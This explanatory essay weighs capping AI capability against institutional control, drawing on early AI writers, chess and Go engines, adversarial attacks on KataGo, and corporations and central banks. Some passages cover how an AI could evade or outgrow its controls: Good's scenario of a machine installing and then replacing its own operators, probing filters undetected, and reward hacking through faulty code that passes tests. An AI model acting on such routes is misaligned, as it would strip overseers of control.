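# Should AI Be Kept Below Human Capability, or Is Superhuman AI the Normal Case?

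## What the question means and where it came from

Whether artificial intelligence (AI) should stay below human capability is a public policy question that grew out of arguments among mathematicians and engineers in the 1950s and 1960s. Some people want governments to forbid AI that exceeds human capability, or to halt development at a fixed point. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues for closing the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose systems smarter than people and building powerful but limited tools instead. Others answer that machines have long exceeded individual people, that more capable machines should be expected, and that safety depends on the institutions that decide what such machines may do. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defends a version of this answer in which the important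 rules restrict what a system may do and know.

Both sides agree that superhuman machines already exist. Aguirre himself lists Go, chess, poker and drone racing among the things AI now does better than people, and he welcomes the results. The two sides disagree about whether AI should surpass people in every area.

### Terms

Capability is what a system can do when given a task and the means to carry it out. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on access, resources and authority as well as capability. A prisoner who can design a bridge has no power to build it, while a clerk who knows no engineering can block it by refusing the building permit. Luuk's term "control" covers much of this difference and means the set of actions a system can execute, given its permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations.

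A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best individual human at that task, even if it is worse than people at other tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ and Aguirre's also requires a high degree of autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers and lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for capability because they can count it before anyone tests the finished system.

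The term "human level" is ambiguous. Aguirre objects to it by asking, "which humans, and at which capabilities is it human level?" Any use of the term needs a standard of comparison, and there are at least three: a typical person, the best expert, and an organised group of people.

Whether a machine is above or below human level depends on which humans it is compared with, as the chess machines of 1960 show. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that they played "a fair amateur game". A typical person, who rarely or never plays chess, would presumably have lost to one. A master would have won easily, and Wiener's friends in the field thought master-level play was 10 to 25 years off. A team of masters analysing together would have been even harder for a machine to beat.

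Even comparing a machine with a single opponent does not settle which is more capable. Wiener also described checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the man who had programmed them but were clumsy in the end game, when few pieces remain and players must manoeuvre into position.

Comparing AI with groups rather than individuals matters most when the task is science or government. Wiener remarked that an individual scientist sees only a small part of a process in which fifty years count as a day. A machine could therefore surpass every living physicist individually and still fall short of physics as an organised activity. Aguirre has the group comparison in mind when he warns that superintelligent systems could supplant companies and nations as well as individuals.

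The effect of a law banning AI "above human level" would depend on which humans the AI was compared with. Measured against a typical person, the chess machine of 1960 would have been illegal, while a law that used an organised group as the standard would permit systems better than any individual human at everything.

### Three claims inside "superhuman is the default"

People who call superhuman AI the normal case, or the default, may be making any of three claims. The historical claim is that machines already exceed people in some respects. The forecast is that AI will come to exceed people generally unless someone stops it. The presumption is that policy should start by accepting superhuman AI, so that anyone who wants a limit has to justify it. Only the forecast is about a default in the ordinary sense of what happens if nobody intervenes.

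The historical claim that machines have outdone people at many tasks is true, but it does not establish the forecast that they will become superior in general. Wiener explained that machines act faster and more precisely than people over a limited range, so they can outdo people at tasks without surpassing human intelligence in any way. Inferring general superiority from a long list of such tasks requires a further reason to think that the remaining weaknesses will disappear too, such as a method that keeps improving results on many unrelated tasks at once.

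*Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), on AI in education, reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that AI already exceeds some human capabilities and may at some point exceed them all, but adds that there was little evidence of the latter at the time. Russell also holds that human and machine capabilities will never be comparable. If he is right, AI may never be level with people. A system could be far ahead at most things while still failing at a few, and then overtake people at those too.

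The forecast does not establish the presumption either. People can expect something and still try to prevent it, as they do when they build levees against floods. The clearest historical example is the English writer Samuel Butler, who comes first in the timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would hold supremacy over the world, and concluded that people should destroy all of them immediately. Aguirre makes a milder version of this argument. He thinks superintelligence is approaching fast on the present course, so he wants governments to change course.

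People can easily mistake a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes for a forecast of what will happen. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a review of 150 years of writing about evolving machines, found that most early writers thought ever more intelligent machines were inevitable, and that only one, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek, seriously considered that people might exert some control over the machines' reproduction. The presumption needs separate premises, such as that nobody could enforce a limit, that a limit would do more harm than good, or that other safeguards would be enough. Someone who rejects the forecast could still accept the presumption, on the ground that the law should permit new technology until someone shows harm.

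### Two safety targets

A capability limit is a rule that forbids building or training systems beyond a stated level, whatever their intended use. Institutional control means controlling capable systems through law, audit, restricted access, monitoring, liability and the power to shut them down. The two can be combined, as in Aguirre's programme, which includes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and regulation that gets stricter as risk increases.

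Luuk's argument for putting control first starts from a schematic formula for an agent's effect on the world, IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every term contains C, so an agent with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is. An agent with full control and knowledge but zero intelligence loses only one of the three terms. The formula expresses Luuk's assumptions and proves nothing by itself, which is presumably why he tested the idea in a simulation.

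In the simulation an agent makes progress by testing hypotheses, some productive and some worthless. Its intelligence is a number β: with probability β it picks the best productive hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. The speed advantage of an agent with intelligence β₁ over one with β₂ is then

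M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r].

As productive hypotheses become rare, M rises towards a limit of β₁/β₂. For a "superintelligent" agent with β = 0.9 and a regular one with β = 0.1, that limit is 9. The measured advantage in a simulated digital setting was 8.6, but it fell to 2.8 when Luuk made ten of the hundred steps wait for outside authorisation. The delays affected the smarter agent more because it had been wasting so little time.

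This is a useful result about delays the agent cannot get around. But people worry most that an agent will invent a quicker test, or talk or hack its way past an authorisation, and the agent here cannot do these things. Luuk treats a break-in as a gain in control, to be prevented separately. He also concedes that the argument is weaker for purely digital work. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, and 9.4 when they were digital.

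Institutional control can fail because the system may be better than its overseers at finding ways around it. A capability limit avoids that problem, but it works only if someone sets the level, measures capability in advance and enforces the limit on everyone who could build a system that exceeds it.

### Early arguments, 1951 to 1970

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme (Turing, 1951). In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Most of the later dispute concerns what has to happen between machines surpassing humans and machines taking control.

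Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described how people could fail to stop a machine in time even if it were no cleverer than they are. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may understand it only after it has finished. To stop a machine, people need both a means of stopping it and the information that it needs stopping, and that information may arrive too late even if the means works perfectly. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand up because they send back no signals about their position.

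In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a grimmer example, a machine that had learned war from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

Learning made the trouble worse because a program's designer no longer knew the reasons for its moves. The simplest game-playing program gave fixed weights to things such as the value and mobility of pieces. A learning program stopped between games, reviewed the record of past play and chose new weights that fitted the games it had won. Wiener wanted people to develop their understanding of machines in step with the machines' performance, and to be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine they could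 not interrupt. He proposed no ceiling on capability, though he rejected the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead faster is always better. He also wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," a tension he thought no amount of care would remove.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

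That is a good answer to anyone who fears that a machine will develop a will of its own. It is a much weaker answer to Wiener, whose bottle factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel was arguing about where a machine's aims come from, while Wiener was arguing about whether people can correct them in time. Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and almost paranoid. In the same comments he noted that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener expected of them in handling information, and that they would soon take over many tasks once thought to belong to people. He is an early example of someone who expected machines to keep gaining on people and saw no reason for alarm.

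The British statistician I. J. Good gave the forecast the form it still has. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo's account includes that condition, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* leaves it out.

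Good's argument depends mostly on his definition. A machine that is superhuman only at checkers can't design other machines, so the argument applies only once a machine is superior in general. Good also compared his machine with any one person, whereas organised groups design computers. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might add little to what a large laboratory already does, so "far surpass" has to mean surpassing the laboratory as well.

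Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By 1970, however, he doubted that people could simply switch it off. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the machine recommends who its operators should be and that they be paid well, then replaces them with robots. It gains power after starting with only the capability to give advice that people follow. This scenario is a serious objection to institutional control, although each early step needs a person's approval, and an institution can forbid a system to choose its own overseers.

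In 1966, Cade argued that restricting the data a government gave its machine would make the machine less useful, while lifting the restriction would give the machine control of the country. He thought some nation would still build one, for fear of being dominated by a rival that had done so. This argument counts against both safety targets, because a state that would loosen its controls to keep up with rivals would also break a limit on AI capability.

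### The eight cases

Early writers had checkers programs to reason from. Much more evidence is available now, including eight cases that bear on the choice between limiting AI's capability and controlling its use. Each case raises its own question as well as three common to all: what was superhuman and by what measure, what kept it in check, and what the case implies for these two safety targets.

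- Chess and Go engines passed every human at one task. Did their safety ever depend on how well they played?
- Corporations and central banks are collectives that exceed any individual. How do people govern something more capable than themselves?
- The "normal technology" argument says to limit AI's power and leave its capability alone. What must be true for that to work?
- Forecasting and persuasion are two skills in which AI was supposed to stay near human level. Has it?
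- With the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026, how far has superhuman capability become the default?
- OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a highly capable model, under institutional controls. What did the controls restrict, and did they hold?
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, and similar proposals would set a legal ceiling. Where does the line fall, and who could enforce it?
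- OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 concerns limits on how far AI may exceed people. Is that a capability limit, a form of institutional control, or some of each?

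## Chess and Go engines: machines that passed every human at one task

In 1960 Wiener's friends thought master-level chess was 10 to 25 years away. Thirty-seven years later, in May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in New York. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before.

Go took longer because a player has far more moves to choose from than in chess and nobody can judge a position by counting pieces. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played the Korean champion Lee Sedol on even terms and won 4–1. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) credits the result with transforming public perceptions of AI. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in all three games of a match in May 2017. That October DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against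 itself and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts AlphaGo Zero's score against the version that had beaten Ke at 89 out of 100.

### Measuring the lead

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, the share of the points that A can expect is

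E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

Only the difference between the ratings matters. If the players have equal ratings, the exponent is 0, so E is 1/2. If A is rated 800 points lower, the exponent is 800/400 = 2, and E is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. In 100 games, A could expect about one point, perhaps from two draws.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives ratings of 3558 for the best engine of July 2020, 2882 for Magnus Carlsen in 2014, the highest human rating on record, and around 800 for beginners. At 676 points below the engine, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about 2% of the points against it. The engine's lead over him is about a third of his lead over a beginner. These comparisons are rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

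The 1997 match was weak evidence that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov. Under the formula, Deep Blue's score corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, and Kasparov would have won the match if one of Deep Blue's wins had been a loss. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any human rating before or since.

In Go, the gap between two players can be measured in handicap stones, the extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start for an even contest. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took two stones against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, and won 2–1. Two stones are worth roughly 18 points of territory, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Before the match, Shin had given himself about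 a 10% chance of winning, and some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. He had also called an even game "currently impossible" to win, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

Three games are a small sample, and The Korea Times quotes Shin as unsure that he could repeat the result consistently. But the match suggests that experts had overestimated the gap and that human players had improved. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three handicap stones to play KataGo evenly. If that is right, Shin may now be stronger than the machine that beat Lee. The commentator Park Jung-sang credited ten years of training with AI. Chess may have gone the same way. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), a study of 2.8 million decisions by elite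 players, describes chess as a field where AI has arguably improved human performance instead of supplanting it. If a law capped AI at the level of the best human, the cap would rise as people learned from the machines.

### How long the crossing took

Researchers at AI Impacts estimated how long programs took to go from beginner to champion level in several games, including draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020) and the video game StarCraft (Korzekwa, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

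| Game | Beginner level | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006: rating above any human's | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994: close to the best human | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017: level with the best human or better | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018: high professional level | about 21 |

The early dates are uncertain because the 1957 chess rating comes from a graph without sources and the Go date rests partly on informed guesses. Some of the end points also give the machines too much credit. The draughts program Chinook took the 1994 title without beating Marion Tinsley, who withdrew after six draws because he had pancreatic cancer. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, but how it compares with people depends on whether it is allowed to issue commands faster than a human hand can.

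Society cannot count on decades of warning. In image classification, programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The decades in the table measure how long researchers took to find good methods. Once they had one, a program could start from random moves and pass every human level within a single training run. To follow a rule to stop at human level, developers would then have to test the system during training, because otherwise they might learn that it had passed that level only after the run had finished.

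For a while, people could still improve on an engine's play by working with it. Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. People can now add little. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that a human partner in chess can hardly do better than defer to the engine. The essay gives no data for this, but the ratings support it, since someone who would score 2% against the engine will seldom be right when the two disagree about a move.

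### Why progress did not stop at human level

A program trained to imitate people tends to play at about their level. If its training rewards it for predicting the move a strong player made, it does best by predicting that player's mistakes as well. It can still surpass the people it copies. Suppose 60 of every 100 players find the best move in some position and the other 40 choose various worse ones. An imitator that always plays the most common move will find the best one every time, and so outplay most of the people it copied. But where most players make the same mistake, the imitator will make it too.

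The Go program KataGo is rewarded for winning, not for playing like a human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes how it learns. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore some continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network so that its first choice is closer to the result of the search and its estimate is closer to how the game ended. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

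A Go program that trains by playing a copy of itself can keep training the same way after it passes the best human. The rules determine the winner equally well in games that no human could have played. The copy improves at the same rate as the program, so it always provides a close contest.

To compare learning from self-play with learning from human games, DeepMind trained a network similar to AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

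Draughts has a limit on performance that comes from the game itself, not from how well people play. In 2007 a Canadian team proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent.

Aguirre (2024) writes in *Close the Gates* that if someone can specify a task precisely, for example with a calculable measure of success, a machine can probably learn to do it, generally better than people can.

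Language models combine the two kinds of training. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, which is imitation. Many then train it further by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, a program that passes a set of tests, or a formal proof whose every step is verified by software. These checks work even if no person could have found the answer, so language models could pass human level on such tasks for the same reason that Go programs did.

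The method works less well for language models. A Go program always has an opponent of its own strength because it can play itself, but a language model needs problems that it solves only some of the time, since it learns little from those it always or never solves. The checks on its answers can also be wrong. If the model writes a faulty program that passes the tests, training rewards the fault, much as the factory in Wiener's example maximised production of bottles that nobody wanted.

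Many important tasks have no automatic check. No program can determine whether a legal strategy was wise or a policy fair, for example. Developers can use human ratings instead, but then the reward depends on what the raters can recognise as good. This brings back some of the pull towards human level, though less than imitation does, because people can often recognise better work than they could produce. How much skill carries over from checkable tasks to the rest is an empirical question that can't be settled by studying games, because a Go program has only one task.

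Practice also has to be quick and safe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That cycle took over two decades, while AlphaZero, the version of DeepMind's program that also plays chess, took a few hours. Developers had to expand each round of driving cautiously because a crash, unlike a lost game, can kill someone.

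### Holes in superhuman play

KataGo beats every professional on even terms, but a program that amateurs can beat has defeated it in more than 97% of games. Wang and colleagues trained that program, called an adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its internals.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both sides pass, and under the scoring rules for computer Go the adversary was ahead at that point. The researchers fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

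Researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired version of KataGo. This adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of a 50-game sample.

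One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone.

Elo ratings give each player a single number, which implies that someone who beats a strong player will also beat a weak one. These results contradict that. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% puts the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat the adversary would rank higher still. Ratings predict results between players who are both trying to play well, but they are of little use when one player has studied the other's blind spot.

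The fault was hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

- KataGo's developer had added positions with ring-shaped groups to a small share of its training games. The improved program defended well against the original adversary. A newly trained one won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.
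- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which they trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the program. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training did help. The last adversary from the nine rounds did better and still won 42% at 65,536.
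- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old one was the cause. The new program reached top human level and lost 78% of its games to an adversary using the same kind of trick.

The researchers suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore odd positions that those copies never create. If they are right, the method that took Go programs past human level also left them vulnerable. KataGo still beats any human who plays normally, but it is not superhuman against play designed to exploit it. People running a hospital or a power grid with a superhuman system would need to know how it performs both in ordinary use and when someone is trying to make it fail.

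### Do games mislead?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that games give people misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They say machines dominate chess because people are slow, but most areas need neither high-speed sequential calculation nor fast reactions. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect few real-world cognitive tasks where AI will outperform people by as much as it does in chess.

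AlphaStar's standing in StarCraft depends partly on how fast it may give commands, but speed explains much less of the strength of Go engines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without search, choosing each move from a single evaluation of the board, plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Tseng and colleagues estimate that with search it becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move. That is a tiny search for a program that can reportedly weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. Most of its strength at 64 visits must therefore come from good judgement of positions, which is closer to what people mean by expertise than to fast calculation.

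Even in chess, faster hardware explains only part of the progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a forum post comparing versions of the engine Stockfish, attributes 30–50% of the gain in Elo to computing power and 50–70% to better algorithms. This is one person's experiment, and the post warns that its results may hold only for fast games. The better algorithms may also just be better ways of searching, so this result is weaker evidence than KataGo's play without search.

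Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that speed mattered during training, if not at the board, because KataGo acquired its judgement by playing far more games than any person could in a lifetime. But this changes their argument, because whether a task depends on fast calculation now matters much less than whether a machine can practise it quickly and cheaply, with a reliable score. Programming and formal mathematics meet that condition fairly well, even though people do both slowly. Running a company or negotiating a treaty doesn't, at least until someone builds a simulation good enough to learn from.

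Few tasks have fixed rules, free practice and an undisputed winner, so results in games are poor evidence of how many tasks machines will master, but better evidence of what happens where those conditions hold. None of these games shows any sign that the human level acted as a barrier. The results don't show whether a collection of such tasks would ever add up to the general superiority that I. J. Good had in mind in 1965.

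### What engines show about limits and controls

A chess engine can play better than any human without threatening anyone, because its only output is a move, which has no effect unless a person or another program acts on it. A law limiting engines to Kasparov's level would have made no one safer, and it would have deprived players of a useful teacher. Chess has also done well since engines surpassed humans. Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play it than ever.

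Engines did cause one real problem, cheating, and chess federations dealt with it by restricting when players may use engines, not how well engines may play. Players may not consult an engine during a game, and officials at important events check them for phones and other devices. This works fairly well in a tournament hall but less well online, where websites often have to infer cheating from the moves. It is a small example of institutional control over a superhuman system, although the rules only have to stop human cheats, since the engine doesn't try to evade them.

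Chess can't establish that institutional control would work for general systems, because chess engines lack both power and the capabilities that could turn access into power. If someone gave Stockfish a bank account and an internet connection, it would still only be able to choose chess moves. A general system with the same access could write messages, find flaws in software and make plans, and its ability to get around its controls might grow along with its other abilities. Chess engines show that superhuman capability isn't dangerous in itself, but they don't show how much of these broader capabilities people can safely control.

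The Go experiments come closer to that question because they show a weaker player beating a stronger one. The adversary's trainers could test KataGo as often as they liked, and it did not change while they did so. People who oversee an AI system could have the same advantages over it if they can run tests on a fixed copy. But an AI system would have them over a software filter that it could probe thousands of times without anyone noticing. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning. The same idea applies to institutions, since an overseer who notices repeated attempts and changes the rules is much harder to exploit than a fixed barrier.

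## Corporations and central banks: collectives that exceed any individual

Unlike chess engines, corporations and states have plenty of power. They own property, hire people, make laws and fight wars, and they do many things no individual could. Several writers have concluded that people have lived with superhuman agents for centuries and must already know something about controlling them.

### The argument that superhuman agents are old

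In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk from December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844. A corporation is a legal person, pursues goals, and can replace any of its employees, including the chief executive. Whatever it sells, it must bring in revenue, or it will go bust or a bigger company will take it over. Stross compared this need to the single goal of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

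In *Emergences* (2019), the computer scientist Danny Hillis made a similar case about corporations and nation states, which he considered superhuman in some ways and very dumb in others. A corporation can track the details of bills going through Congress as no citizen can, and Hillis thought governments therefore increasingly respond to corporations more than to people. He also thought such organizations develop goals nobody chose. For example, he said nobody at Facebook decided to encourage conspiracy theory groups, but its business model had that effect. He suggested that people who worry about future AI should first work out how to control corporations, which ought to be easier.

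The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was in the audience, objected that people had become much healthier and safer as corporations and nation states grew. Hillis had partly conceded this in an earlier essay, *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), where he wrote that people could not feed themselves without such organisations, even though the organisations had outgrown anyone's ability to fully understand and control them. He replied to Gopnik that technology had since done more to increase the power of large corporations than to help the people trying to influence them.

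Hillis argues that no individual can control a corporation because of Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics. His version of the law, that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls, is too strong. A thermostat with two settings can keep a room warm without tracking the air molecules, because it only has to correct the temperature. Similarly, a judge can order a corporation to stop selling a product without being able to direct everything it does.

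François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, used collectives to argue against the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted. He held that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science, and that individual brains are modules in this larger system. He concluded that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that a single AI, like a single person, could not design something better than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Chollet's essay at length.

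Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues agree in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that markets, bureaucracies and democracies handle information that no individual could. A price, for example, condenses a vast number of facts about production into a single figure that buyers can use without knowing any of them. But they think it is a mistake to see such systems, or large AI models, as agents. In their view, the models summarise and reorganise what people have written. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* also calls it a category error to treat these models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

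Whether a collective is an agent matters for control, because an agent may resist. A price is not an agent and won't try to evade a carbon tax, although the companies that pay the tax may. Markets are also a better comparison for a model that answers questions than for one that carries out long tasks by itself.

### How a group can outperform its members

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and nobody's answer affects anyone else's. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

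P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. This comes to about 98%. On average about 61 people will be right, and it takes unusually bad luck for that number to drop to 50. Three such voters would reach 65% and eleven would reach 75%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

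The gain shrinks if people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the evidence is misleading on one question in five, and each person has a 20% chance of being right on those questions and a 70% chance on the rest. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority now gets almost all the misleading questions wrong and almost all the others right, so it is right only about 80% of the time, even with a million more voters.

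A group that beats its average member may not beat its best one. If one of the 101 voters were right 99% of the time, the others would do better to follow that person, provided they knew who it was.

Companies gain more from dividing up work than from voting. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an encyclopedia article by Yudkowsky, gives the example of Boeing, where one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. As a result, Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any of its engineers could alone, which makes it superhuman at designing aircraft.

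### The limited company and its controls

Before 1844, founding a company in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross recounts that the Joint Stock Companies Act of that year let people register a company for a fee, creating a legal person separate from its owners. Parliament later added limited liability, which means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much the company owes.

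Limited liability lets thousands of strangers pool their money in a business that none of them runs. It also weakens oversight, because owners who cannot lose their homes have less reason to watch the managers. Other controls had to make up for this, and they developed slowly. In 1856, a year after introducing limited liability, Parliament dropped compulsory audits for most companies and did not bring them back until 1900.

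Most controls on companies restrict what they do. A charter used to confine a company to a stated purpose, so a canal company could not lawfully open a bank, but most companies today may carry on any lawful business. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, and criminal law can reach its managers personally. Arbital points out that this personal risk matters a lot, because if a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who took the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit. Shareholders elect directors, and citizens elect the lawmakers who write company law.

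Competition law comes closest to a capability limit. Authorities can block a merger before the combined firm has harmed anyone if they expect it to be too strong for its rivals and customers to restrain. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil. But competition law restricts market power, and a firm may still become as good as it likes at refining oil.

Employees can also refuse to carry out a company's plans, or report them. Arbital notes that even tobacco companies, which have behaved psychopathically towards the outside world, consist of people who would balk at a plan to kill everyone. This limits what companies will do, but only very loosely, since tobacco companies found enough willing staff. The check is also getting weaker. Hillis observed that employees could once ignore a company policy that was unkind or made no sense, but now the policy is often built into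 software they cannot override. A company that replaced its staff with AI would lose this check altogether, unless the AI also refused.

Several controls can fail at once, as they did at the American energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001. Enron hid debts in outside partnerships, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts while also earning consulting fees from the company. In August 2001 a vice-president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman of an accounting scandal, and he passed the matter to a law firm that already worked for Enron. The board, the auditor and the lawyers all relied on Enron's managers for information, and the auditor and lawyers also relied on them for fees. The errors of these seemingly separate safeguards were therefore correlated, like those of voters who have all seen the same misleading evidence.

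### The independent central bank

A central bank sets interest rates for a whole economy, using more data than any individual could collect. But a small committee makes the decision, and at the Bank of England it has nine members. A university economist may understand inflation as well as any of them and still have no say over interest rates. The bank's influence comes mostly from its legal authority, and only partly from superior capability.

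Legislatures give central banks independence because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before an election even if this causes inflation later. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes three checks that still hold the banks to account: they publish minutes of their meetings, their leaders must testify before legislators, and politicians can replace those leaders when their terms end. These checks work separately, so politicians may still replace the governor of a bank that explains itself badly. The checks also depend on legislators being able to tell, with help from staff economists, whether the bank is doing its job.

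An inflation target makes that judgement easier. In Britain the government sets the target, now 2%, and the governor must write an open letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. When inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, anyone could see the miss without understanding the Bank's economic models. It was much harder to say whether the Bank was to blame, because energy prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. The governor stayed in office after explaining the misses in a series of letters.

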